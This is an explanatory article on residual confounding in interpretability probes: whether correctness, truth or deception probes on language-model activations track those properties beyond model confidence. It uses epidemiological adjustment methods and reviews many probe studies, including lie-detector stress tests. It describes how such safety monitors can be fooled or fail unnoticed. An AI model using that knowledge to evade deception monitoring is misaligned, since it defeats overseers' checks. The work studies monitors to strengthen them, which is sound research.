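# Residual confounding in interpretability probes: testing whether a probe tracks a property beyond model confidence

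## What it means to say a probe tracks a property beyond confidence

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is deceiving its user. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they work inside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued grammatical and other information that activations contain. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of such information.

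Many recent probes are meant to detect properties that matter for safety, such as truth and deception. Researchers often claim that a probe tracks its named property beyond the model's confidence, and support this by showing that the signal persists among answers of similar confidence. Confidence is a suspected confounder, a variable related to both the probe's output and the label that can produce an association between them. Epidemiologists face the same problem in studies of disease, and they call the confounding that remains after an imperfect adjustment residual confounding.

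In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The probes had AUROC scores between 0.80 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For four of the models, they also tested methods that use only the model's output, which scored 0.44 to 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the probes.

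Cho and colleagues do not treat the gap as proof that the activations contain information about truth that confidence lacks. They decline to claim that internal signals are superior in general, because the gap closed on three ordinary question sets for the one model they checked. On those sets, asking the model whether its answer was correct gave 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier on its activations gave 0.91 to 0.97. Even on TruthfulQA, where the gap is wide, it is not obvious what the gap is evidence for.

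### Probes and their scores

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of activations for each token, 4,096 numbers long in a mid-sized model such as Llama-3.1-8B. To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a layer and a token (often the last one). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and uses the sigmoid function to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The probe score is P = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and does not change the model.

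Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the model and the probe are trained separately. A successful probe therefore establishes a correlation between activations and a property, but does not show whether the model uses that property. The result is also specific to the setting in which it was obtained. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) state in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that claims that a network represents a property, such as truth, as a direction among its activations are well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the property and dataset.

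AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a probe whose scores are all far too high can still have a perfect AUROC.

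*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives a small-scale example with a correctness probe. A model with 2.6 billion parameters answered 170 school mathematics problems four times each, giving 680 answers, 407 of them correct. Answer length and token probabilities, which can be measured without access to activations, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.731. A probe on the activations reached 0.745. Combining the probe with those features reached 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over the features alone (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112).

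Kirin later found faults in this test. The text given to the probe sometimes stopped where the reference number first appeared, so where it stopped depended on the label. Many answers also counted as wrong only because the model reached its length limit. The numbers are therefore more useful as an example of the comparison than as evidence about the model.

### Internal confidence and the scores that stand in for it

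Internal confidence, U, is how sure a model is of an answer. It is a state inside the model, though it may not be a single one. Nobody observes U, so researchers compute a confidence score, C, instead. Several such scores are in common use.

| Confidence score | How researchers compute it | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Top token probability | The probability of the likeliest next token, at one position or averaged over an answer | Several acceptable wordings share the probability |
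| Entropy | −Σ p log p over the probabilities of the next token; high when the model spreads its bets | Choice of wording, as above |
| Sequence log-probability | The sum or mean of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | Length, rare names, unusual phrasing |
| Stated confidence | The model's reply when asked for a percentage or a phrase | The wording of the request |
| P(True) | The probability of "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct | The wording of the question |
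| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning, take the entropy over the groups | Number of samples, method of grouping |

For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the top token probability is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33 (with natural logarithms). If both tokens have a probability of 0.5, the entropy rises to 0.69. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has a log-probability of log 0.45, which is about −0.80, or an average of −0.40 per token.

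These scores measure different things. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) elicited stated confidence from five models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats token probability and entropy as measures of how likely the generated text is, and explicitly not of the model's belief in its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes Kumaran's finding that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later commit to an answer or abstain than whether the answer was right, while token log-probabilities tracked correctness.

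The field's inconsistent use of "confidence" adds to the difficulty. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the word means the model's internal representation of correctness, which is close to the opposite of its usual role as the confound to rule out. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses "confidence probe" for a probe trained on whether final answers were correct. Two groups could therefore train the same probe on the same labels and disagree on whether to call it a truth probe or a confidence probe.

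### Why confidence is a rival explanation

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 500 it is 90% confident and gets 450 right; on the other 500 it is 60% confident and gets 300 right. A probe that tracks only confidence gives every answer in the first group a high score and every answer in the second a low score. Of the 750 right answers, 60% have high scores, compared with 20% of the 250 wrong answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher with probability 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Another 44% of pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.70. This would be a respectable result for a truth probe, even though the probe cannot distinguish right from wrong answers given with the same confidence.

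Within either half, though, every answer has the same probe score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Binning generalizes this check by grouping items into bins by confidence and testing whether the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones within each bin.

Partial correlation does a similar job in one step. It is the correlation between two variables after removing from each the part that a third predicts. For the probe score P, the label Y and the confidence score C, the formula is

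r(P,Y | C) = [r(P,Y) − r(P,C) × r(C,Y)] / √[(1 − r(P,C)²) × (1 − r(C,Y)²)]

Suppose a probe picks up only confidence. Its score correlates 0.8 with the model's internal confidence, which correlates 0.5 with correctness, so the score correlates 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with correctness. If C measured internal confidence perfectly, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, and controlling for C would correctly remove the whole association.

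A small diagram shows the structure behind both calculations, with internal confidence U at the top. An arrow runs from U to the confidence score C, because internal confidence shapes the model's token probabilities and stated percentages. Another runs from U to the probe score P, because the activations that feed the probe encode confidence along with much else. A line joins U to the label Y, since a model tends to be more confident about what it learned well and to get those things right. It is an open question whether an arrow also runs from the named property to P.

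Epidemiologists draw such diagrams with an exposure, such as smoking, and an outcome, such as a disease. Here P takes the place of the exposure and Y the outcome. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* defines a confounder as a common cause of exposure and outcome or a proxy for such a cause. The route from P through U to Y is what Dyer (2025), in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, calls a backdoor path, which starts with an arrow into the exposure and carries an association that is not an effect of the exposure. Holding U fixed would block this path, but researchers can hold only C fixed. That blocks it only partly, because C is an imperfect proxy for U and still varies within each bin. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* notes that restriction, stratification and regression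 are all ways of conditioning on a variable. The same logic and hazards therefore apply to binning and partial correlation.

Epidemiologists study what smoking does to people, but a probe score does nothing to the answer it is meant to assess. Researchers compute P after the fact, and changing it would not change whether the answer is right. The causal effect of P on Y is therefore zero, however well or badly the probe tracks truth. The disputed question is which state of the model makes P vary. This is a question about measurement, like whether an intelligence test actually measures reading speed. Epidemiological tools still help, because wrong conclusions about what a probe measures come from the same unblocked paths, but "the effect of P, adjusted for C" is useful only as evidence about what P measures.

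### Three claims of rising strength

"Tracks truth beyond confidence" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest often appears in support of the strongest.

The weakest is added prediction, which means that P improves the prediction of Y beyond what a particular score C provides. A researcher can test this by fitting one model with C and another with both C and P, then comparing them on held-out items. Kirin's increase from 0.731 to 0.797 is a result of this kind. In medicine, Dyer distinguishes testing for added prediction from adjusting for confounders. A researcher may adjust a new blood marker for the known predictors of heart disease to learn whether it adds anything to them. Adjusting for confounders answers a different question, even where the regression looks the same.

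An engineer who uses a probe to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer usually needs it only to improve prediction. A probe that simply reads internal confidence more accurately than token probabilities do is still useful, because it helps the monitor catch more errors. But the engineer should compare the probe with a fair set of baselines that take little compute. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers to a question. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question. In such cases, the engineer can use the text classifier and doesn't need the model's activations.

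Comparing a probe's AUROC with that of a confidence score is a poor substitute for testing whether the probe improves prediction when added to the score. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares correctness probes on code-writing models with the models' own confidence. In one model, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, against 0.838 for token entropy, on only 19 programming problems. In another, it was 0.677, against 0.703 for log-probability. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the best probe and the best output-based score nearly tied on the Brier score, a mean squared error for probabilities, at 0.184 and 0.187. A probe that picks up only confidence would produce a tie, but so would two unrelated signals of equal strength, and combining those would improve prediction a good deal.

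A very wide gap like the one on TruthfulQA is more informative. The probe scores 0.94 there and the confidence measures score near 0.6, so the probe almost certainly adds information to those measures. That conclusion applies only to the measures compared. Cho and colleagues' main comparison includes P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy, but not the log-probability of the answer itself. P(True)'s score also varies for the same model on TruthfulQA, from 0.64 in the main comparison to 0.48 in a rerun on 500 items.

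A stronger claim is that P reflects something other than U. Showing that P improves prediction beyond C does not establish this, because the probe may pick up the part of U that C misses. Cho and colleagues took activations from the dataset's answers, so the probe may respond to the probability the model assigned to each answer. Similarly, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

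In another of Kirin's experiments, on logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, predicted eventual correctness at 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. Much of the probe's signal may therefore have been question difficulty, which a model could easily represent as a kind of uncertainty. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the signal, because when given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time.

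The strongest claim is that P reflects the named property itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows how far this is from the previous claim. It ran one truth probe, built on earlier work by Marks and Bürger, through several tests. When true answers were the unlikely ones, the probe scored 0.982. A probe that merely followed likelihood would have scored near 0, so this one was tracking something other than likelihood. When true answers went against the model's instructions, the same probe scored 0.070, ranking false but obedient answers above true ones in about 93% of pairs.

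The second result is also ambiguous. In similar data that the paper used to train a new probe, the false but obedient answer received more than 99% of the two candidates' combined probability, so obedience and output probability can favor the same answer. Under either reading, the probe passed a hard test against likelihood but still failed to follow truth.

Deception probes face the same difficulty. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), every response had the same label for lying, yet probes could still distinguish which instructions the model had received. A probe can therefore score highly at separating honest from deceptive instructions without detecting lies. A probe that predicts one label well can also fail on a closely related one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. Their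 probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

A scientist who writes that a model represents truth, or that it knows a statement is false while asserting it, needs this strongest claim, as does an auditor who wants to accuse a model of deception. Supporting the claim requires ruling out more than confidence. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) singles out answer length as a nuisance variable to control. There is some reason to do so, since length predicted correctness better (0.687) than token confidence did (0.569) in Kirin's mathematics test.

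When conditions change, an engineer who only wanted a working monitor can also need to ask the scientist's question of what the probe tracks. Cho and colleagues' probes, trained on TruthfulQA alone, averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 across three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the larger, instruction-tuned models. If engineers don't know why a monitor works, it may fail without their knowing why, and testing it on held-out items from the old data won't reveal the problem in advance.

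### When adjusting for confidence misleads

Too little adjustment can leave confounding in place, but adjustment can also distort the result, depending on which variables cause which.

Suppose a model has an internal truth signal that partly determines its confidence. Epidemiologists call a variable that lies between a cause and its outcome a mediator, and adjusting for one when estimating the total effect is over-adjustment. Adjusting a probe for confidence would likewise remove real signal. If confidence followed the truth signal exactly, all answers in a narrow confidence bin would have nearly the same truth signal, and a perfect truth probe would have nothing left to separate. A null result within bins would therefore not refute the claim that the probe tracks truth.

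Suppose the probe score P and the confidence score C each correlate 0.9 with the truth signal, correctness Y correlates 0.6 with it, and the errors are independent. Then P and C each correlate 0.54 with Y and 0.81 with each other. Adjusting for C lowers the correlation between P and Y from 0.54 to 0.21. A researcher might conclude that most of the probe's correlation with correctness came from confidence, although by construction all of it came from the truth signal.

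The same three correlations, and the same adjusted value of 0.21, could also arise if the hidden variable were internal confidence and the model had no truth signal at all. A researcher might then conclude that the probe tracks something beyond confidence because a signal persists after adjustment, when it persists only because C measures confidence imperfectly. Collecting more items with the same three measurements would not help distinguish the two situations. That requires knowledge of how C arises, different data, or an intervention on the model.

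Over-adjustment can enlarge an association as well as shrink it. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated study of education and breast cancer. More education leads to less smoking, which lowers cancer risk, while education's other effects raise it. The total effect of education was a 2-percentage-point rise in risk, but after adjustment for smoking it appeared to be 13 points. The paper adds that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partially adjusts for the mediator itself. Probe researchers are usually in this position because they cannot measure U and bin on C instead.

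Probes on misconception questions can show a similar inflation, because the model is often confident and wrong on them. If P correlates 0.3 with correctness (Y) and 0.4 with confidence, and confidence correlates −0.2 with correctness, adjusting for confidence raises the correlation between P and Y from 0.30 to 0.42. This increase may reflect only the unusual negative correlation between confidence and correctness on that dataset, so it isn't necessarily evidence in the probe's favour.

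Conditioning on C creates a different problem when C is a common effect of two causes, which epidemiologists call a collider. It can make independent causes correlated. In the example from *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, ear infections and throat infections are independent in the population but correlated among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, because a patient there without an ear infection probably came about their throat.

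Confidence scores are good candidates for common effects because top token probability rises both when the model has learned the answer and when the answer has familiar wording. Suppose, adapting the sum Z = X + Y that *Causal inference* borrows from Judea Pearl and his co-authors, that knowledge and familiarity are independent, each is 0 or 1, and the confidence score is their sum. The model is right exactly when it has the knowledge, so familiarity does not predict correctness over all items. In the middle bin, where the score is 1, each item has either knowledge or familiar wording but not both, so every familiar item is wrong and every unfamiliar one is right. Within this bin, a probe that picks up only wording separates right from wrong perfectly once its sign is reversed, and a probe trained there would learn the reversed sign. This reversal is typical. *Methods in causal inference.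 Part 1* explains that when two causes both raise a common effect, conditioning on that effect makes them negatively associated.

Correlations alone cannot show whether C is a confounder or a common effect, because C correlates with P and Y in both cases. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* warns that a common effect can appear to pass the usual checks for a confounder. The researcher has to justify the direction of the causal arrows using knowledge of how the confidence score is produced. For instance, stated confidence probably has more causes than token entropy, since an instruction to sound certain can raise it without changing the model's knowledge.

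None of this is a defect for the engineer. In the toy case, a probe for familiar wording shows how much of the confidence score to discount, so a monitor that combines the two will catch more errors. But a scientist would be wrong to conclude from the same result that the probe tracks truth.

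## Binning on confidence: how much confounding remains

Binning removed all of the confounding in the 1,000-question example because the model had only two confidence levels, 90% and 60%. Real confidence scores take many values, so answers in the same bin have similar but rarely equal confidence.

Consider a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 in which half of the answers have a confidence of 0.62 and half have 0.78. Suppose the model is calibrated, so it gets 62% of the first group right and 78% of the second. A probe that tracks only confidence gives the second group higher scores. This group contains 56% of the bin's right answers but only 37% of its wrong ones, so the probe's AUROC within the bin is 0.60. If the two confidences were 0.69 and 0.71, the AUROC would be 0.51.

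Confidence can still confound the comparison within a bin only if both the probe score and correctness change with confidence inside that bin. Narrower bins weaken both relationships, so the remaining confounding shrinks quickly at first. Statisticians worked out how quickly long before probes existed.

### Cochran's percentages and a harmless exposure

Suppose a researcher compares the blood pressure of smokers and non-smokers, and the two groups also differ in age. The researcher can reduce the bias from age by comparing the groups within age bins and averaging the differences. In 1968 the statistician William Cochran worked out how much bias this method removes when the trait being compared is continuous, as blood pressure is. Brenner and Blettner (1997), in *Controlling for Continuous Confounders in Epidemiologic Research*, report his finding that two bins remove about 64% of the bias,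 three about 79%, four about 86%, five about 90% and six about 92%.

Cochran assumed that the trait rises or falls steadily with the confounder, and he made assumptions about the confounder's distribution. These percentages apply to equal-sized bins of a normally distributed confounder, measured without error, when the trait varies linearly with it. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman later built on Cochran's work to argue that two categories remove most confounding and that researchers rarely need more than about five.

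Brenner and Blettner object that this can be too few bins when the confounder is strong and the exposure has little or no effect, which is what a skeptic of a probe suspects. To measure the problem, they simulated a million people with an exposure that had no effect on disease. The exposure correlated 0.7 with a confounder, and each standard deviation of the confounder doubled the odds of disease. The correct odds ratio for the exposure is therefore 1, but without adjustment the set-up implies a ratio of about 1.6.

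Splitting the confounder into two categories left an odds ratio of 1.31, and five categories left 1.11. On the log scale that logistic regression uses, five categories left more than a fifth of the false association, about twice the share expected from Cochran's percentages. Entering the confounder as a single linear term removed the bias.

The linear term was correctly specified in that scenario, but it also did well when the risk was J-shaped or jumped at a threshold. Categories did better only when a cutpoint fell on the threshold. Brenner and Blettner warn that they examined a small range of cases. They also tried replacing the continuous exposure with a yes-or-no version, as a researcher does when turning a probe score into a verdict before adjusting for confidence. A linear term then controlled the confounding less completely, and some scenarios needed quadratic and cubic terms as well.

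### The correlation that bins leave behind

To derive how much confounding binning leaves for a probe, suppose that internal confidence U, the probe score P and correctness Y are jointly normal, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. P has correlation a with U, and Y has correlation b with U. Suppose also that P and Y are related only through U. The probe then tracks only confidence, and the unadjusted correlation between P and Y is ab.

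Let L be the share of U's variance that the adjustment captures. With bins, this is the variance between bin averages, and 1 − L is the share that remains inside the bins. Within bins, P and Y still share that remaining part of U, which gives them a covariance of ab(1 − L). The variance of P within bins is a²(1 − L) from confidence plus 1 − a² from everything else, or 1 − La². For Y it is 1 − Lb². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the leftover correlation:

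r(P,Y | bins) = ab(1 − L) / √[(1 − La²)(1 − Lb²)]

The formula gives a correlation of ab when there is no adjustment (L = 0) and 0 when the adjustment captures all of U (L = 1).

Suppose the probe tracks confidence closely (a = 0.9), confidence predicts correctness fairly well (b = 0.6), and the confidence score measures U without error. The table shows how much confounding remains with equal-sized bins. The AUROC column converts each remaining correlation to an AUROC, assuming that half of the answers are right and that probe scores are normally distributed among both right and wrong answers. The last column gives the approximate number of test items at which a correlation of that size reaches significance at the 5% level.

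| Bins | L | Correlation left | Equivalent AUROC | Items for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 230 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 6,200 |

The values of L for two, three and five bins are Cochran's percentages. Five bins capture 90% of the variance in confidence but leave 24% of the correlation between P and Y. Binning reduces their covariance to a tenth of its original size, but it also cuts the spread of P roughly in half, because most of the variation in P reflects confidence. The correlation therefore falls by less than the covariance. This effect is stronger for probes that track confidence more closely. If the probe tracked confidence perfectly (a = 1), five bins would leave a correlation of 0.23.

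Correctness is a yes-or-no label, so the joint normality is an approximation and the exact figures will differ on real data, but the calculation is still a useful benchmark. If a probe's correlation with correctness falls from 0.54 to 0.13 after a researcher makes five bins, a probe that tracks only confidence would produce the same result. If it falls only to 0.40, coarse binning of an accurate confidence score cannot explain the remaining correlation, because even a probe that measured confidence perfectly would be left with 0.23.

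Significance tests do not distinguish residual confounding from a signal beyond confidence. On 10,000 items, the remaining association of 0.06 after ten bins is almost six standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in ten million. A paper could truthfully report that the signal persists within ten confidence bins and is highly significant, even though the probe tracks only confidence. Adding data makes the result more significant but does not reduce the confounding, because the bins stay the same width.

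It helps to decide in advance how large an effect must be to count. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* does this when comparing how often a correctness probe misses two kinds of wrong answer: those where a single step put a correct answer out of reach, and those where a correct answer stayed within reach throughout. The researchers first compared miss rates within four bins of how solvable the problem was before the model began reasoning. They then fitted a logistic regression with that variable and three others, and required a difference of at least 0.08. The difference was 0.125 in the larger model and 0.037 in the smaller one. They did not count the 0.037 difference as an effect, even though its interval excluded zero.

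The same caution applies to *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's confidence predicts correctness within four bins of stimulus strength, a measure of how easy a perceptual judgment is. The odds ratio was 2.02 on a contrast task with 48,000 trials and 1.23 on a shape task with 12,000. The shape result has a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷, but differences in strength within bins could still produce an odds ratio of 1.23 if the bins are wide enough. A second analysis on all trials is more reassuring because it compares predictions from stimulus strength with and without confidence. Adding confidence raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.970 on the contrast task and from 0.908 to 0.922 on the shape task.

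### Why language-model confidence is hard to bin

The table assumes equal-sized bins and a normally distributed score, but language models are often close to certain, so their probabilities are often near 1. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correct answers to questions about events before the model's training cutoff cluster near an average log-probability of zero (a probability of 1 per token). The averages for right and wrong answers differ by only about 0.05, and the two distributions overlap heavily.

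Equal-width bins group very different confidence levels together when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The differences are easier to see in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values at both ends. A bin from 0.5 to 0.6 runs from 0 to 0.4 in log-odds. The bin from 0.9 to 1.0 starts at 2.2 and has no upper limit, with 0.99 at 4.6 and 0.999 at 6.9. A calibrated model is wrong on one in ten answers at 0.9 and one in a thousand at 0.999.

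Within confidence bins, a confidence-only probe looks best where the model is most confident. If half of the answers in the top bin have a confidence of 0.90 and half have 0.99, the probe's AUROC in that bin is 0.72. The same gap in the middle of the scale, between 0.50 and 0.59, gives an AUROC of 0.55. A researcher who plotted the results by bin might conclude that the probe detects something special about confident errors, which would be appealing for a safety monitor.

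Epidemiologists call this pattern a spurious interaction, in which an association seems to differ between groups because the leftover confounding differs. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* (Thoresen, 2019) gives an example with 377 Norwegian medical students. Lung function rose with height at similar rates in men and women. But after Thoresen split height at the 90th percentile for each sex, being tall seemed to add 65 litres per minute to peak airflow for men and only 16 for women, a statistically significant difference.

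Thoresen treats categorization as an extreme form of measurement error and gives a formula that shows how much more information uneven bins lose. The correlation between a normal variable and its two-way split is h/√(pq), where p and q are the shares of items on each side of the cut and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. Squaring this correlation gives L, which is 0.64 for a cut at the median but only 0.34 when 90% of the items fall on one side.

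Adding bins where there are few answers hardly helps. Suppose there are ten equal-width bins and 90% of the answers land in the top one. Even if the other nine bins removed every difference in confidence among the remaining answers, L would be only 0.36. In the running example with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the leftover correlation would be 0.44, compared with 0.32 for two bins holding equal numbers of answers. Readers therefore need to know how many answers are in each bin, as well as the number of bins, to judge how much confounding remains.

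Stated confidence poses another problem because it takes only a few values. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks models to choose among ten phrases, each covering a tenth of the probability scale, with "Almost certain" for everything from 0.9 to 1.0. Researchers who have only this reply cannot divide that top range further, however many items they collect.

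In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), models could also keep or withdraw their answers. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 96% of its wrong answers, so binning on this choice would put nearly all of its errors in one bin. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, three Gemma 3 models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565. Binning on such ratings removes little confounding at any bin width.

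### A split at the median in practice

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, test whether their probes track truth or confidence. They studied 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five datasets of true and false claims. They asked each model whether each claim was true, recorded the probability of "Yes", and kept the half of the claims for which this probability was furthest from 0.5.

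On that confident half, they subtracted the AUROC of the probability of "Yes" from the AUROC of the probe, for two kinds of linear probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is an ordinary logistic regression. The table gives the median AUROC difference across models and the share of claims in the confident half that the models judged wrongly.

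| Dataset | Mass-mean probe | Logistic probe | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.18 | +0.30 | 39% |
| Geometry of Truth (short factual statements) | +0.03 | +0.13 | 12% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | +0.02 | +0.12 | 17% |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | +0.01 | +0.07 | 18% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | +0.05 | +0.02 | 26% |

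Gorbett and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful where models are often confidently wrong, as on TruthfulQA, and that elsewhere probes add little beyond confidence. An overseer choosing between the probe and the model's own verdict can use the table to see which one better ranks claims about which the model is sure.

However, the comparison does not hold confidence fixed. Keeping the confident half amounts to using a single wide bin, in which confidence may range from modest to near certainty, and both scores can benefit from those differences. The probe could also perform better just by measuring internal confidence more accurately. Suppose internal confidence correlates 0.9 with the probe score, 0.7 with the probability of "Yes", and 0.6 with truth. If both scores are related to truth only through internal confidence, they correlate 0.54 and 0.42 with truth. Using the same conversion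 as before, their AUROCs over all claims would be about 0.82 and 0.74. This advantage of 0.07 is as large as most of the median differences in the table, even though both scores would be measuring the same state.

The extreme cases also suggest that a large advantage for the probe can reflect a poor output score as much as a good probe. The largest difference in AUROC, +0.54, was for the logistic probe on GPT-J-6B, an old and small model, using the Geometry of Truth dataset. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model's own answers must have scored 0.46 or less, which is below chance. On the same dataset, Llama-70B showed a difference of zero with both probes.

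The two scores also differ because the probes were trained on labelled examples from each dataset, while the models answered without any. Gorbett and colleagues note that recalibrating the probability of "Yes" would only move its threshold, so it would not change the AUROC. But a trained probe can also learn cues specific to a dataset, which may reflect neither truth nor confidence. The RTE results are also noisy, since the dataset has only 277 items in total.

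A researcher could make the median split a sharper test without new data. Within the confident half, they could predict truth from a smooth function of the log-odds of "Yes", then check whether adding the probe's score improves the prediction. This would remove the confounding that comes from the width of the bin, but not the confounding that comes from using one token's probability to measure internal confidence.

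### Finer adjustments and what they cost

The simplest fix is to use more bins with equal numbers of items. These quantile bins contain the same items whether the researcher sorts by probability or by log-odds, but the log-odds scale shows how wide each bin is. Using log-odds also requires precisely recorded probabilities, because 0.9996 and 0.99999 both round to 1.000 at three decimals, although the chance of error differs forty-fold.

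As bins get finer, some eventually contain no wrong answers. If 1,000 items are split into 20 equal bins, each bin holds 50. Where the model is right 99% of the time, about 60% of such bins would contain no wrong answers and could not be used to compare right answers with wrong ones. The estimate then depends mostly on the less confident items, which may matter least to someone looking for confident errors.

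A regression on confidence itself keeps the differences within bins that binning discards. A researcher can predict correctness from the probe score and the log-odds of confidence, using a spline (a curve made of pieces that join at chosen points) if the relation may be curved. In Brenner and Blettner's simulations, linear splines with more than three pieces controlled confounding satisfactorily in most scenarios, including those with a yes-or-no exposure. The result depends on the shape the researcher allows. If the curve is too stiff where confidence values cluster near 1, confounding remains there, and if it is too flexible, it may fit noise.

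Regression can also adjust for several confidence scores at once, whereas splitting three scores into five bins each would produce 125 cells, many of them nearly empty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) combines two forms of stated confidence with a log-probability measure into one baseline. A correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66, close to the baseline's. Comparing the probe with only one of the three scores could have made it look more distinctive than it was.

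Small test sets limit what regression can show. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model's answers to a family of physics questions are sensitive to misleading shortcuts. The probe scored 0.760 and a fitted entropy baseline scored 0.727. Adding activations to a predictor that already used all the other inputs raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with 135 families the interval for this gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so the data are compatible with either no gain or a large one.

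Instead of binning answers, a researcher can use close matching, which pairs each wrong answer with a right answer of nearly the same confidence and compares their probe scores. Answers without a close match drop out, so the result applies only to the range of confidence where right and wrong answers overlap. Some confounding remains if the small gaps within pairs tend to run in one direction, for example if the right answer is usually slightly more confident. The researcher should therefore report the average signed confidence gap, in log-odds, with the result.

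*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is a good example of how to report the differences that remain after binning, although it matches on text length rather than confidence. The study copied activations from one trial into another and used quantile bins to pair trials with questions and answers of similar length. It reports how often the bins matched (94% to 100% of cases for answers) and the average difference that remained within bins (0.3 to 0.5 tokens for answers and 1.5 to 2.7 for questions). Probe papers that bin on confidence could give the same information in one line.

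A more flexible approach fits two regressions, one predicting the probe score from confidence and one predicting correctness from confidence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, build a test on what these regressions leave over. For each item, the researcher multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (Pᵢ − predicted Pᵢ) × (Yᵢ − predicted Yᵢ)

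If the probe and correctness are related only through confidence, these products should average about zero. The test statistic is √n times their mean, divided by their standard deviation, where n is the number of items. The researcher compares it with a standard normal distribution. Any regression method works if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so each error can shrink fairly slowly. With cross-fitting, the researcher fits the regressions on one part of the data, calculates the products on another and then swaps the parts, so that a flexible method cannot fit the noise in the items it is tested on.

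This test uses only the average, so it can miss a probe that scores right answers higher at low confidence and wrong answers higher at high confidence, since the two effects cancel. The alternative of testing the prediction errors for any dependence at all can produce false alarms, as Shah and Peters show. If the spread of both errors grows with confidence, large errors in one variable will tend to accompany large errors in the other, even when the two variables are independent at every level of confidence.

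### What a test of conditional independence can promise

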